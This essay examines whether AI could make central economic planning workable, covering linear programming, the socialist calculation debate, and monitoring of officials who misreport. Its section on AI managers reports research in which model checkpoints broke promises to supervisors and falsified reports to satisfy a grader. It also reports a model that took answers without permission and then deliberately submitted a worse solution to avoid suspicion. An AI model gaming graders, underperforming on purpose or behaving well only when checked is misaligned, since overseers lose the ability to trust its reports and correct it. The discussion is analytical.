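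A centralized state trying to build industry quickly could limit its plan to several thousand industrial inputs, such as metals, chips, transformers and machine tools. An ordinary computer could balance supply and demand for these every day. In 1943, American planners directed much of war production by allocating just steel, copper and aluminum. The large estimates of the computing needed to plan 12 billion goods matter mainly for planners who also want to replace consumer markets.

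### Nobody can build six tenths of a steel mill

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth tonne of steel takes the same inputs as the first. Real factories have fixed costs. If a region needs 60,000 tonnes of steel a year and the smallest efficient mill makes 100,000, the solution to a linear program may be to build six tenths of a mill. The planners must build a whole mill or none, and the choice affects where to put the railway, the power station and the next mill.

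A yes-or-no choice at each of 50 possible sites gives about a quadrillion combinations, and 300 sites give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Modern solvers rule out whole groups of combinations at once by proving that they cannot contain the best answer. American grid operators use such solvers every day to decide which power stations to start, and accept an answer once they can show it is very close to the best. Solvers work better on some problems than others, and no known method is fast for all of them.

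Economies of scale also make shadow prices misleading. Suppose a mill is expensive to build but then makes steel for 50 roubles a tonne. If the price of steel is also 50, the mill never earns back the cost of building it, so a manager who follows prices will not build it even when the country badly needs the steel. Samothrakis lets the recipes change with the scale of production, but the method is only sure to find the right answer when the problem is convex, meaning that half of one workable plan combined with half of another is always workable. That condition fails here because a half-built mill cannot make steel. Economies of scale cause trouble for markets too, because an industry with high fixed costs tends towards monopoly.

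Some arguments against planning describe this difficulty in terms of exponential time, and those need restating. Choosing which plants to build is an NP-hard problem. For many such problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that the number of steps needed to solve one of them, the logic puzzle 3-SAT, grows exponentially with its size. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Shalizi assumes in a footnote to his essay that nobody can do drastically better on such problems than trying the candidate answers one after another. That is now false for 3-SAT, because the number of steps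 the new algorithms need grows more slowly than any exponential.

The refutation removes a reason to think that large plans must be impractical, but it does not make them practical. Whether P equals NP, meaning whether a quick method exists for all problems with quickly checkable answers, is still open. An algorithm can also run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to use. If choosing among n possible plants took 2^√n steps, then 10,000 plants would take 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years on a machine doing 10^18 steps a second. Governments have never had the best plan, though, and a planner who accepts a good one does not have to wait that long.

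### Computers in Moscow and Santiago

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for those prices in less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

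In 1962 Victor Glushkov, a Soviet computer scientist, proposed a national network that would link factories to regional computer centres and to Moscow. It would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. The Soviet leadership refused to pay for it, and the ministries built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. The leading Soviet computer of the late 1960s, the BESM-6, did about 800,000 operations a second. The fastest machines now do more than a trillion times as many.

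Soviet economists built input-output models on computers, but Gosplan did not plan with them. Barkley Rosser, an American economist, wrote in a comment on Shalizi's essay that the models were less detailed than the actual plans. Planners instead adjusted the previous year's figures piecemeal. So the Soviet Union never properly tried computerized planning, and its failure is weak evidence about what computers could have done.

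Chile's socialist government tried something more modest than calculating a plan for the whole economy. In 1971 the British management theorist Stafford Beer began designing Project Cybersyn, in which state factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex every day. A computer program checked the figures for unusual changes, and managers tried to fix a problem locally before passing it to a higher level. This shortened the time it took to respond to breakdowns, which was probably a better use of a slow computer than economy-wide planning. In October 1972 the government used the telex network to move supplies around a truckers' strike. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could tell whether it improved production.

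### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero's June 2026 paper tests a planner against two simulated markets. The program generates imaginary economies, called worlds, with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with some error, solves x = Ax + d and gives priority to essential sectors. In the basic market, firms adjust output to expected profit, and prices rise or fall with shortages over ten rounds. The second market, called a meta-market, smooths prices more and has larger supply reserves. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven measures, including shortages, inequality, quality, corruption and pollution, and combines them into one loss, where lower is better.

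| Average loss | Planner | Basic market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five further worlds | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fuel and transport crisis | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 100 extra worlds with harsher conditions | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Fernández Salguero also had the program search for conditions that would make the planner lose, and the planner won every time. In the fuel crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential needs unmet, compared with 78 percent for the basic market and 67 percent for the meta-market.

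Most of this result comes from how the program treats the markets. It assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, and no new firm can enter however high the price goes. The planner can order output in every sector. The program also gives the planner the true table of recipes and a rule that raises essential supply towards 94 percent of demand, and it fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The scoring counts all of the planner's output as available to customers. In the steel example, it would count all 134 tonnes as delivered, although mills and mines use 34 of them.

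Fernández Salguero lists these flaws and concludes that the simulation cannot show planning to be better. Despite the paper's title, the simulation doesn't test polycentric planning either, because no regional planner in it makes any decisions. Its sounder finding is that the algebra took a tiny fraction of a second. Fernández Salguero expects most of the effort in a real planning system to go into data, security, legal review and human decisions.

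### Planning inside companies

Large companies already plan on a very large scale. By the mid-2000s, according to P2P Foundation, Walmart was tracking more than 680 million distinct products a week and 20 million customer transactions a day, and its systems reordered goods from suppliers automatically. That is more than fifty times Nove's count of Soviet products, though recording and reordering a product is much easier than deciding how to make it. *Non-market socialism is feasible* quotes Cockshott's point that Honda could not build a car without a detailed list of physical parts, and that most of what companies tell each other concerns quantities and specifications, not prices.

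Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in a 2019 book, discussed by Econlib, that Walmart shows planning works. They contrast it with the American retailer Sears, whose chief executive split it into competing units that often worked against the company as a whole. Sears was already in trouble, so its decline is weak evidence against internal markets, but Walmart shows that a central office can coordinate thousands of shops and suppliers for decades.

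Markets make Walmart's planning much easier. It learns the cost of a towel from suppliers who compete to sell it one, and it can drop any of them without deciding what their workers and looms should do next. Its goal, profit, is also simple. Shalizi at first wrote that planning works inside firms only because profit gives them a clear goal, but later accepted that other goals could be just as clear. A state that mainly wants more steel, robots and shells has a goal nearly as simple as Walmart's, and if it trades with the rest of the world, it can look up the price of steel there.

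## Can AI give planners the knowledge that markets produce?

The world price of steel exists because steelmakers own their steel and sell it to buyers who could have spent the money on something else. If every country planned its economy, planners would have no world price to look up. Economists have argued for a century about whether planners could find a substitute.

### Prices without owners

The argument began in Vienna after the First World War. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Otto Neurath claimed the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that money might become unnecessary. His colleague Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that such a government could not tell what its own resources were worth. People in a socialist state would still trade consumer goods. If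 the state handed out tobacco coupons, smokers might swap one cigar for five cigarettes, and officials would have to respect that rate. But the state would own every mine and machine and never sell them, so no exchange would show their value.

Suppose planners can run a railway through a hill or around it. The tunnel would take 5,000 more tonnes of steel, and trains on the longer route would burn 400 more tonnes of coal every year. Engineers can work out both quantities exactly and still not know which route costs the country less, because they cannot subtract coal from steel. A private railway would multiply each quantity by its price and compare the two in money.

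Kantorovich's shadow prices partly answer Mises's objection to central planning, because planners can calculate them without owners or sales. But someone still has to supply the figures for the calculation.

Lange proposed setting prices by trial and error so that planners would not need most of those figures. Shops would sell consumer goods as usual, and a Central Planning Board would set the prices of inputs. Each state manager would have to use the cheapest mix of inputs and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. Suppose steel costs 30 roubles a tonne, and at that price factories order 140 tonnes while mills offer 100. The Board raises the price to 35, and orders fall to 130 while offers rise to 110. At 37.5 the gap is 10 tonnes, and at 40 it closes, so the Board has found the right price without knowing how any factory works.

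Lange thought this would improve on a real market, because the state could share income more equally and plan long-term investment more steadily. The economist Robert Heilbroner recalled that people at the time felt Lange had decisively won (quoted in Boettke, Candela and Truitt, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*).

Friedrich Hayek objected that Lange's state would need many inspectors to check whether managers had chosen the cheapest method. An inspector would have to compare what a manager did with everything the manager could have done, which takes about as much knowledge as running the factory. Lange's method also suits standard goods better than special ones, because planners adjust prices when stocks run low or pile up. They can do this for steel plate, but nobody keeps a stock of turbines designed for one dam.

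### What Hayek thought planners could not know

Hayek gave the best-known version of his argument, later called the knowledge problem, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that a body of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing of a machine that stands partly idle, a worker whose skills an employer could use better, or spare stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and that knowledge is worthless a week later.

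Hayek thought this kind of knowledge could not reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A report of 500 pumps in stock doesn't show whether the right pump is in the right town. He added that economic problems arise only because things change. If a country could draw up a plan and keep to it for years, planning would be much easier.

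Prices avoid this difficulty by conveying only the information people need to act on. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has failed. Its price rises, and users economize without knowing why it became scarce. Some switch to other materials, whose prices rise in turn, so people who have never thought about tin also adjust.

### How few numbers a market needs

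Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied with Hayek, later found a way to measure this advantage. He counted how many numbers people must exchange to confirm that an outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

*How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht, 2023) illustrates the measure with three buyers, who value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers, whose costs are $0, $1 and $2. An all-knowing oracle announces a price of $1.50 and says who should trade. The buyers at $3 and $2 and the sellers at $0 and $1 agree to trade, and the other two agree to stay out. Their agreement proves to an outsider that the price is right, although nobody has revealed a valuation. The oracle has sent six numbers, one price and five trades, because the sixth trade follows from the others. In general, n people trading L goods for money need n × L numbers.

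A planner could instead ask all six people for their valuations, which also takes six numbers, so the market has no advantage in such a small example. A market needs fewer numbers when there are many goods, because how much people want one good depends on what else they have. With 1,000 people and 100 goods, a market needs 100,000 numbers. A planner would have to ask each person how much they want every good and how each good affects the value of the others. That takes at least 5,150 answers per person, or about 5 million in all. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that no system with efficient outcomes can use fewer numbers than a competitive market. In 1982 James Jordan proved that no other such system can use as few.

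The proofs rest on strong assumptions. They measure only how many numbers are needed to check a price once somebody has found it, but real traders have to find it first. They assume that no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, and that no factory harms its neighbours. They also rule out the large fixed costs that make prices misleading in heavy industry. Jordan's result is narrower because it covers only trade in goods that already exist.

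Albrecht is right that AI cannot change the ranking, since a market will need the fewest numbers however fast computers become. But the ranking matters less when numbers are so easy to send. Five million numbers would have swamped a planning office in 1945, but they now cross a fast internet connection in under a second. Albrecht's stronger argument is that the mathematics depends on people knowing their own valuations and being able to state them, while much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot put it into words.

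### The case that AI can move local knowledge

In a speech quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that planning would grow over three decades because data and AI would let planners find the market's invisible hand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue more carefully, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, that AI can read old paper records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns too large for a person to notice, such as signs of fraud across millions of payments. Head offices can then store and copy that knowledge for almost nothing. Walmart's sales data, for example, can show headquarters the surplus stock that Hayek expected only a local shopkeeper to know about.

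The model has a headquarters and two managers, each of whom could be running a café. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so headquarters cannot just order a manager to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. Managers make that effort only if they expect a share of what it earns. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. The managers cannot form a business without headquarters.

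The manager joins last in two of the six possible orders and joins a business that has only headquarters in one. In the other three, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. Ownership doesn't change what the manager adds by joining last, so only the other four orders matter.

Let V be what a little more effort earns when headquarters and one manager run one café. If headquarters owns both cafés it can coordinate them, which multiplies the return to λ·V, where λ is at least 1. A manager who owns a café and works alone earns α·V, where α lies between 0 and 1, and a manager who owns nothing earns nothing alone. The part of the reward that depends on ownership is therefore

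headquarters owns the cafés: (1/6)·λ·V

managers own the cafés: (1/6)·V + (1/2)·α·V

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. If a manager working alone gets a fifth of the usual return (α = 1/5), coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 percent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by supposing that each neighbourhood's knowledge stays in its manager's head and that a café is useless without it. Headquarters and one manager now gain nothing from owning the second café, because its manager isn't there to run it. So λ disappears from the first line, and the managers work harder if they own the cafés. If AI can turn their knowledge into data, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies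 again.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it collects. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K)·(1 + α·(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, coordination must multiply the return by about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, by 2.4 if it can handle 50, and by 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI that can process more reports therefore helps the centre even if it provides no new information about any café.

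The conclusion depends on how much knowledge can be transferred, which is an assumption of the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters already used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' market share rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. But these companies, like Walmart, rely on market prices, and Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a firm works only because outside markets supply those prices. The retail evidence therefore supports the case for larger firms better than the case for a national plan.

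Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list cases that favour local decisions, such as rare situations with little data and reactions that must happen faster than a signal can travel. AI can spread knowledge outward from the centre too, so a café manager who has headquarters' expertise on a phone may need headquarters less.

### Larger planners in a larger economy

In their interview with Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil expected sensors, trainable AI workers and larger central models to help planners. Besiroglu noted that human chief executives don't have bigger brains than their staff. Patel added that a company could copy an AI worker along with its tacit knowledge.

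Hayek's followers often argue that people can't pass a skill on to central planners if they can't describe it. Copying a trained model transfers a skill without anyone having to describe it. Makers of self-driving cars already do this when they install the same trained driving model in every car.

Erdil warned that it is not enough to show that AI weakens each of the old objections to planning. AI would also enlarge the economy that planners have to run. Suppose automation gives a country ten times as many factories, and each changes its products every week instead of every year. The planner would then have about 500 times as many changes to follow, so even with 100 times its old capacity it would have fallen further behind.

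Firms would have AI too. Boettke and colleagues point out that firms can have computing power similar to a planner's, and argue that all the firms together will always use more knowledge than one planning board. "Always" is too strong, since a board that sees every firm's data can notice things that no single firm can, such as two plants about to order the same scarce transformer. But their argument is a good reason to compare a planner who has AI with a market that has it too.

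### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek's modern followers think Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat knowledge too much as if it already exists and only needs to be moved. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that computation cannot replace discovery through competition. In the passages quoted by Conversable Economist, they describe the market as "a social learning process" and say that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and no change has assumed the problem away.

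The Cosmos Institute gives the example of Sony's Walkman, launched in 1979. Sony's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. People came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so a planner with perfect records of what they bought in 1978 would have missed this demand.

This is a good argument about new products, but it doesn't show that only a market can discover them. A state can pay several teams to try different designs, as the Soviet Union did with rockets. It is harder for a state to fund an idea that most officials think is foolish, and then to end the project if they turn out to be right. In a market, an entrepreneur needs only one willing investor to try such an idea, and runs out of money if customers stay away. AI could make trials cheaper by simulating them, but a simulation of customers has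 to be based on what customers have already done.

Philosophers and economists still disagree about how far Hayek's argument applies. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the view that advances in computing make no difference, and say that recent proposals for planning already respond to those advances. At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, has sided with Hayek. It wrote that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and that collecting it for a central AI runs into the same difficulty that planners faced, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026).

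Preferences raise a separate problem. A reader who commented on Forethought's podcast post argued that a very capable AI could learn what it takes to make a chair without consulting a carpenter, but might not learn what each person would give up to have one. If the chair costs $40 to make, the economy should produce it for someone who would pay $100 but not for someone who would pay $30. These two people may look alike to a planner, and if the chair is free, people have little reason to admit that they hardly want it.

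AI can already predict much of what people buy, but it learns to do so from records of people spending their own money at real prices. A state that replaced shops with rationing would stop producing those records. Planners can avoid this by leaving consumer markets alone, as both Mises and Lange assumed they would. A group of AI systems that all share one goal may be an exception. They would have no private wishes to hide, so collecting what they know would be an ordinary communication problem.

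Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, raised a different objection in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Even if an AI could do everything a market does, he wrote, it would put too much power in one place. He argued that Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible from Ukraine. Better information doesn't help people whose government intends to harm them, though false information also contributed to deaths in China's Great Leap Forward. Acemoglu's objection is a reason not to want an AI planner, but it would do little to deter a dictator who cares more about building factories than about people's welfare.

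Acemoglu also worried that AI would centralize market economies, because a few companies were coming to control the information that people and firms use. He proposed regulation to keep decisions spread out. If he is right, a market democracy could lose some of its variety of ideas even without a central planner.

### When the state knows what it wants

Consumer preferences matter much less when a state is mobilizing its industry than when it is running a consumer economy. The table compares what planners need to know in each case.

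| Question | Consumer economy | Industrial mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| What should factories make? | Whatever millions of people come to want | A short list that the state sets |
| How much is each product worth? | What buyers would give up for it | What commanders and engineers judge it to be worth |
| Which processes work? | Known to engineers and operators, or still unknown | The same |
| Which suppliers can deliver? | Known to their customers | The same, with more new suppliers |
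| What has just broken? | Known on the factory floor | The same, with more new machines |

Hayek's followers have their strongest case in the first two rows, but mobilization largely removes the problems those rows describe. In a consumer economy, planners who forecast demand from past patterns run into the differences that Boettke and colleagues describe, such as one family wanting a large house and another a large garden. A mobilized state can ration housing and ignore both wishes for a few years. Planning stays this simple only while the state knows which weapons or robots it needs, and a rival's new design can change what it needs.

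Mises's problem also shrinks. A state that starts from a market economy inherits its prices. Those prices go out of date as the state moves more resources into industry, but a computer can then work out shadow prices for steel or power from the new plan.

But most of Hayek's examples concern production. He wrote about idle machines, spare stock, and one supplier "stepping in at once" when another fails. He noted that even a large mechanized plant relies on the market for roof tiles, stationery and many kinds of equipment it cannot make itself. A factory run by robots would still need bearings and seals from elsewhere. AI should help planners most with facts that a machine can record, such as which presses are idle or which warehouse holds spare bearings. It can also learn some skills from videos, as when a robot learns to weld from footage of experienced welders.

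Some facts about a production process can be learned only by trying it. The US Army could not have learned from even a perfect inventory of the world's presses that the machines it bought for its Mesquite shell plant would fail, but it might have learned this from a full demonstration. Better simulation could replace some of these tests, and would help private manufacturers as much as state planners.

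In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, mobilization favours central decisions because coordination is very valuable. A hull without valves is useless, and a factory that makes naval valves has few other customers, so λ is high and α is low. But they also expect local decisions to do better in turbulent periods, when people must react quickly to new facts, and a mobilizing economy is turbulent because it has many new plants and missed deliveries.

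During World War II, the American War Production Board allotted three metals, and contractors decided how to use them. With AI, a similar board could allot hundreds of scarce parts, such as ships' propulsion machinery, and revise the allotments every day, while engineers in the plants still decided how to make things.

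## Can AI stop officials and managers from misreporting and gaming targets?

A board that revises its allotments every day relies on figures from the factories. The board wants ships' engines on time, but the plant manager who fills in the report wants a bonus, a promotion or a quiet month. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal depends on an agent who has different aims and knows more about what actually happened. A state hierarchy has several layers of this problem, because a provincial governor is the ruler's agent and also the principal of the city officials below. A false figure from one workshop can reach the top if officials at every level look better for accepting it.

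Bigger rewards don't solve this. Suppose the centre pays a city official a reward b for each point of improvement in the city's reported air quality. The official can really clean the air by x points, which costs kx²/2 in quarrels with local factories, or fake m points, which costs cm²/2 in effort and risk. The official does some of each, and stops when one more point would cost as much as it earns. That gives x = b/k and m = b/c, so the fake share of the reported improvement is

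m/(x + m) = k/(k + c)

The fake share doesn't depend on the reward b, because doubling b doubles both the real improvement and the faking. If faking a point is a quarter as hard as cleaning the air (c = k/4), four fifths of the reported improvement is fake. If monitoring makes faking four times as hard as cleaning (c = 4k), the fake share drops to one fifth. AI could help by making faking harder, or it could replace the official altogether.

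### Watching the officials

China's air-pollution monitors give unusually good evidence on the effects of closer monitoring. The central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, but for years the cities reported their own readings. In the mid-2010s the central government switched to stations that upload their data automatically.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings from just before and just after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automated monitoring. A new monitor doesn't change the weather, and cities switched on different days, so a sudden jump points to earlier false reporting. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose 35 percent at once and stayed up. If the air itself had not changed, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.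 *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that the estimated jump was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities but statistically significant in only 33 of them. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so the false figures had probably kept some people from protecting themselves.

None of this required AI, and officials could still interfere with the sensors. They sprayed water near them, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings fell too low. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms, which it chose by national tender and paid itself so that no city paid its own inspector.

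Cities found another way to pay the firms that ran their monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, the probability that a city gave other government contracts to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent. After a city signed such a contract, pollution fell at its ground stations but not in satellite measurements, and inspectors took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. They roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's gain in the cities that signed these contracts.

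*Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Lin Yang, 2026) gives reasons for caution. The satellite data average over squares 10 kilometres wide, so if polluters moved a few kilometres away from a station, its reading would fall without any tampering while the satellite showed no change. A city might also hire the firm simply because the two already work together. Even if the contracts were bribes, the reform still made cheating more expensive, because cities that had once tampered for free now had to give firms business. In the algebra above, c went up, though not by enough. Cheaters also risked punishment. In Linfen in 2018, bureau officials and staff of one of the six firms blocked sampling inlets and blew air at them with electric fans, which cut the readings by 30 to 50 percent. Sixteen people were detained, and the former director went to prison for two years.

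Pressure on one number can also distort behaviour elsewhere. China's river stations detect only pollution from upstream, so officials have a reason to be strict with factories just above a station and lenient with those just below it. *E vs G*, a paper on Chinese companies, links the automated air monitors to earnings manipulation. Gaming is not limited to autocracies. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious gaps in their data and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

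### What an AI auditor could add

AI could run tests like these on every factory every day. The input-output table that helps planners balance a plan also helps them catch false reports. If a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a mill that reports 100,000 tonnes of steel but received only 30,000 tonnes of coal has almost certainly inflated its output. To be believed, its manager would also have to fake the coal deliveries, the electricity bill and the outgoing freight, which other people record. Trade figures in autocracies stay fairly accurate for much the same reason, as Martinez pointed out. AI could compare all these records at once, which would otherwise take a great many honest clerks.

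The method works less well against a manager who hides how much a factory could produce, because unused capacity burns no coal. Sensors can show that a press is idle, and AI can compare a plant with a hundred similar ones, but a new kind of factory has no similar plants to compare it with. In Frey's account, Soviet planners had this problem whenever technology changed, and an industrial explosion would change technology constantly.

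An auditor also has to decide how much suspicion is enough to accuse a factory of cheating. Suppose 500 of 10,000 factories are cheating. A sensitive setting that catches 90 percent of the cheats but also flags 10 percent of the honest factories would flag 450 cheats and 950 honest factories. A stricter setting might catch half the cheats and flag 1 percent of the honest factories. It would wrongly flag only 95 factories but miss 250 cheats. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but the auditor still has to choose a setting. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma in political repression, where a low threshold provokes a backlash and a high one causes rulers to miss real threats. It cites China as an example of a government that swings between the two. In industry, false accusations would give honest managers a reason to keep secret reserves.

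Someone must then act on what the AI flags. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of a system for detecting tax fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the system flagged did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the flags, so its response was slow and inconsistent. An agency could fix that, but it would not want to if it or its minister profited from the fraud.

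### Replacing the manager

The pollution study contains a strong hint that officials game targets to advance their careers. China's senior city leaders have to retire at 60 and must be able to serve at least three years in a new post to take it, so those aged 58 or over when the National People's Congress meets can't expect promotion. Fisman's team found the rise in contracts only among younger leaders. If older leaders didn't buy off their inspectors because they had nothing left to gain, an AI manager with no salary, rank or family might not do so either.

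An AI manager would also be easier to supervise than a human one. A ministry could read its records, test it on a simulated factory and install a copy of the best one in every plant. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* argues that, in police work, AI helps autocrats with the loyalty problems of depending on human agents. A planner might hope that using AI to run a tractor plant would help in the same way.

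But training can also teach an AI manager to game targets. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can learn to do the tasks well, or it can learn to work out what the grader checks and supply that. Both earn high scores as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell from the scores alone which one the model has learned.

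Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second version on documents stating the reverse. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table gives the share of cases in which each version broke its promise.

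| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

More training made the model follow the supposed grader more closely in both directions. When it had an honest grader in mind, the late version kept its word more often than the early one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports. When the experiment was repeated with harmless questions of coding style, the late model again sided with the grader more often, while its preferences among users, leadership and the law changed little. The increase was clear in some kinds of task and doubtful in others.

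The researchers checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. It mostly identified them correctly, though a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader in three of four tests. With another model, trained to cheat on tests, the gap in one coding habit rose from 33 points to 86. These rates show that ordinary training for ability can produce an agent that pursues a high score, but they don't show how often finished products break promises, because the o3 copies had no safety training.

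If a ministry trains its AI managers to maximize tonnes of glass, they may learn to make heavy glass, as the Soviet glass factory did. They would probably find loopholes better than human managers. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case that resembles Soviet managers' misreporting. In Anthropic's tests, its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

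Punishing an AI manager for misreporting may not stop it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) warns that training against misconduct may only change what the model expects graders to reward. The model would then behave well wherever it expected to be checked. If copies of one model ran the economy, their faults would also be correlated. Human managers cheat in different ways and to different degrees, but the copies might all overstate the same figure in the same week.

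Planners would still have powers over AI managers that they never had over people. The experiment is an example, because no Soviet inspector could have copied a factory director, convinced the copy that nobody was checking quality, and watched what it did. When inspectors find a fault in one copy of an AI manager, they can also look for it in all the others. Whether AI managers would game targets less than people probably depends on whether such testing keeps up with the models and whether the ministry can write down what it really wants.

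### When the problem is at the top

Even honest reports would not fix some of the old failures of central planning. Soviet leaders rescued firms they knew were losing money, so better information from AI would not have removed the soft budget constraint. It also would not stop a ruler from changing priorities every few months and leaving plants half-built.

Better monitoring can make the ratchet effect worse. If the ministry takes two years to notice that a factory can make more, the manager earns two good bonuses first. If AI reveals the new capacity within a week, the ministry can raise the target before paying any bonus, so the manager has no reason to look for improvements. To preserve that incentive, the ministry would have to promise to leave the target alone, but Soviet planners broke a similar promise to the Shchekino chemical plant. AI managers that work without bonuses would avoid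 this problem, provided their training had not taught them to hold back.

Rulers may themselves be the reason they get bad information. Political scientists use the term "dictator's dilemma" for the problem that people tell a ruler less of the truth the more they fear the ruler. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper, models how this gets worse over time. Repression removes immediate threats but raises what the dictator stands to lose by falling from power. The dictator therefore prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, and their bad advice makes serious mistakes more likely. In the model, a rational ruler can end up misinformed without choosing to be.

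*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could leave autocratic leaders even less aware of their mistakes. It describes governments as systems that act, observe the results and correct themselves. Democracies get corrections from elections, newspapers and opposition parties, which are noisy but hard to silence. An autocracy has fewer such sources, so it relies more on data that its own policies have shaped. If police arrest members of a group that officials distrust, a model trained on arrest records will recommend watching that group, and the new arrests will appear to confirm the suspicion. If software deletes online complaints about a bad policy, leaders will see fewer complaints and may think the policy works.

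After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online network for reporting disease, but local authorities didn't use it when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. They punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. In China's campaign against rural poverty, officials moved people from village homes into city flats to improve the statistics, and some of those people became poor again.

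Censorship provides some evidence for the argument about data. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese citizens avoid sensitive subjects or use puns and coded language, which leaves the censors' AI with fewer examples to learn from. Governments can partly make up for this with uncensored text. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang in which posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China did not censor, made a censorship model significantly more accurate. Censored text can also affect AI that companies in democracies build, according to Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem*.

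The argument that fear distorts feedback applies more to politics than to factories. Fear doesn't change what a sensor on a stamping press records, and a shortage of bearings shows up on the assembly line whatever officials report. Fear matters most in the few large decisions that nobody can measure in advance, such as whether to build a new kind of weapon or to admit that a favourite project has failed. In 1958, Mao's officials could count the grain, but they could not safely report the true figures.

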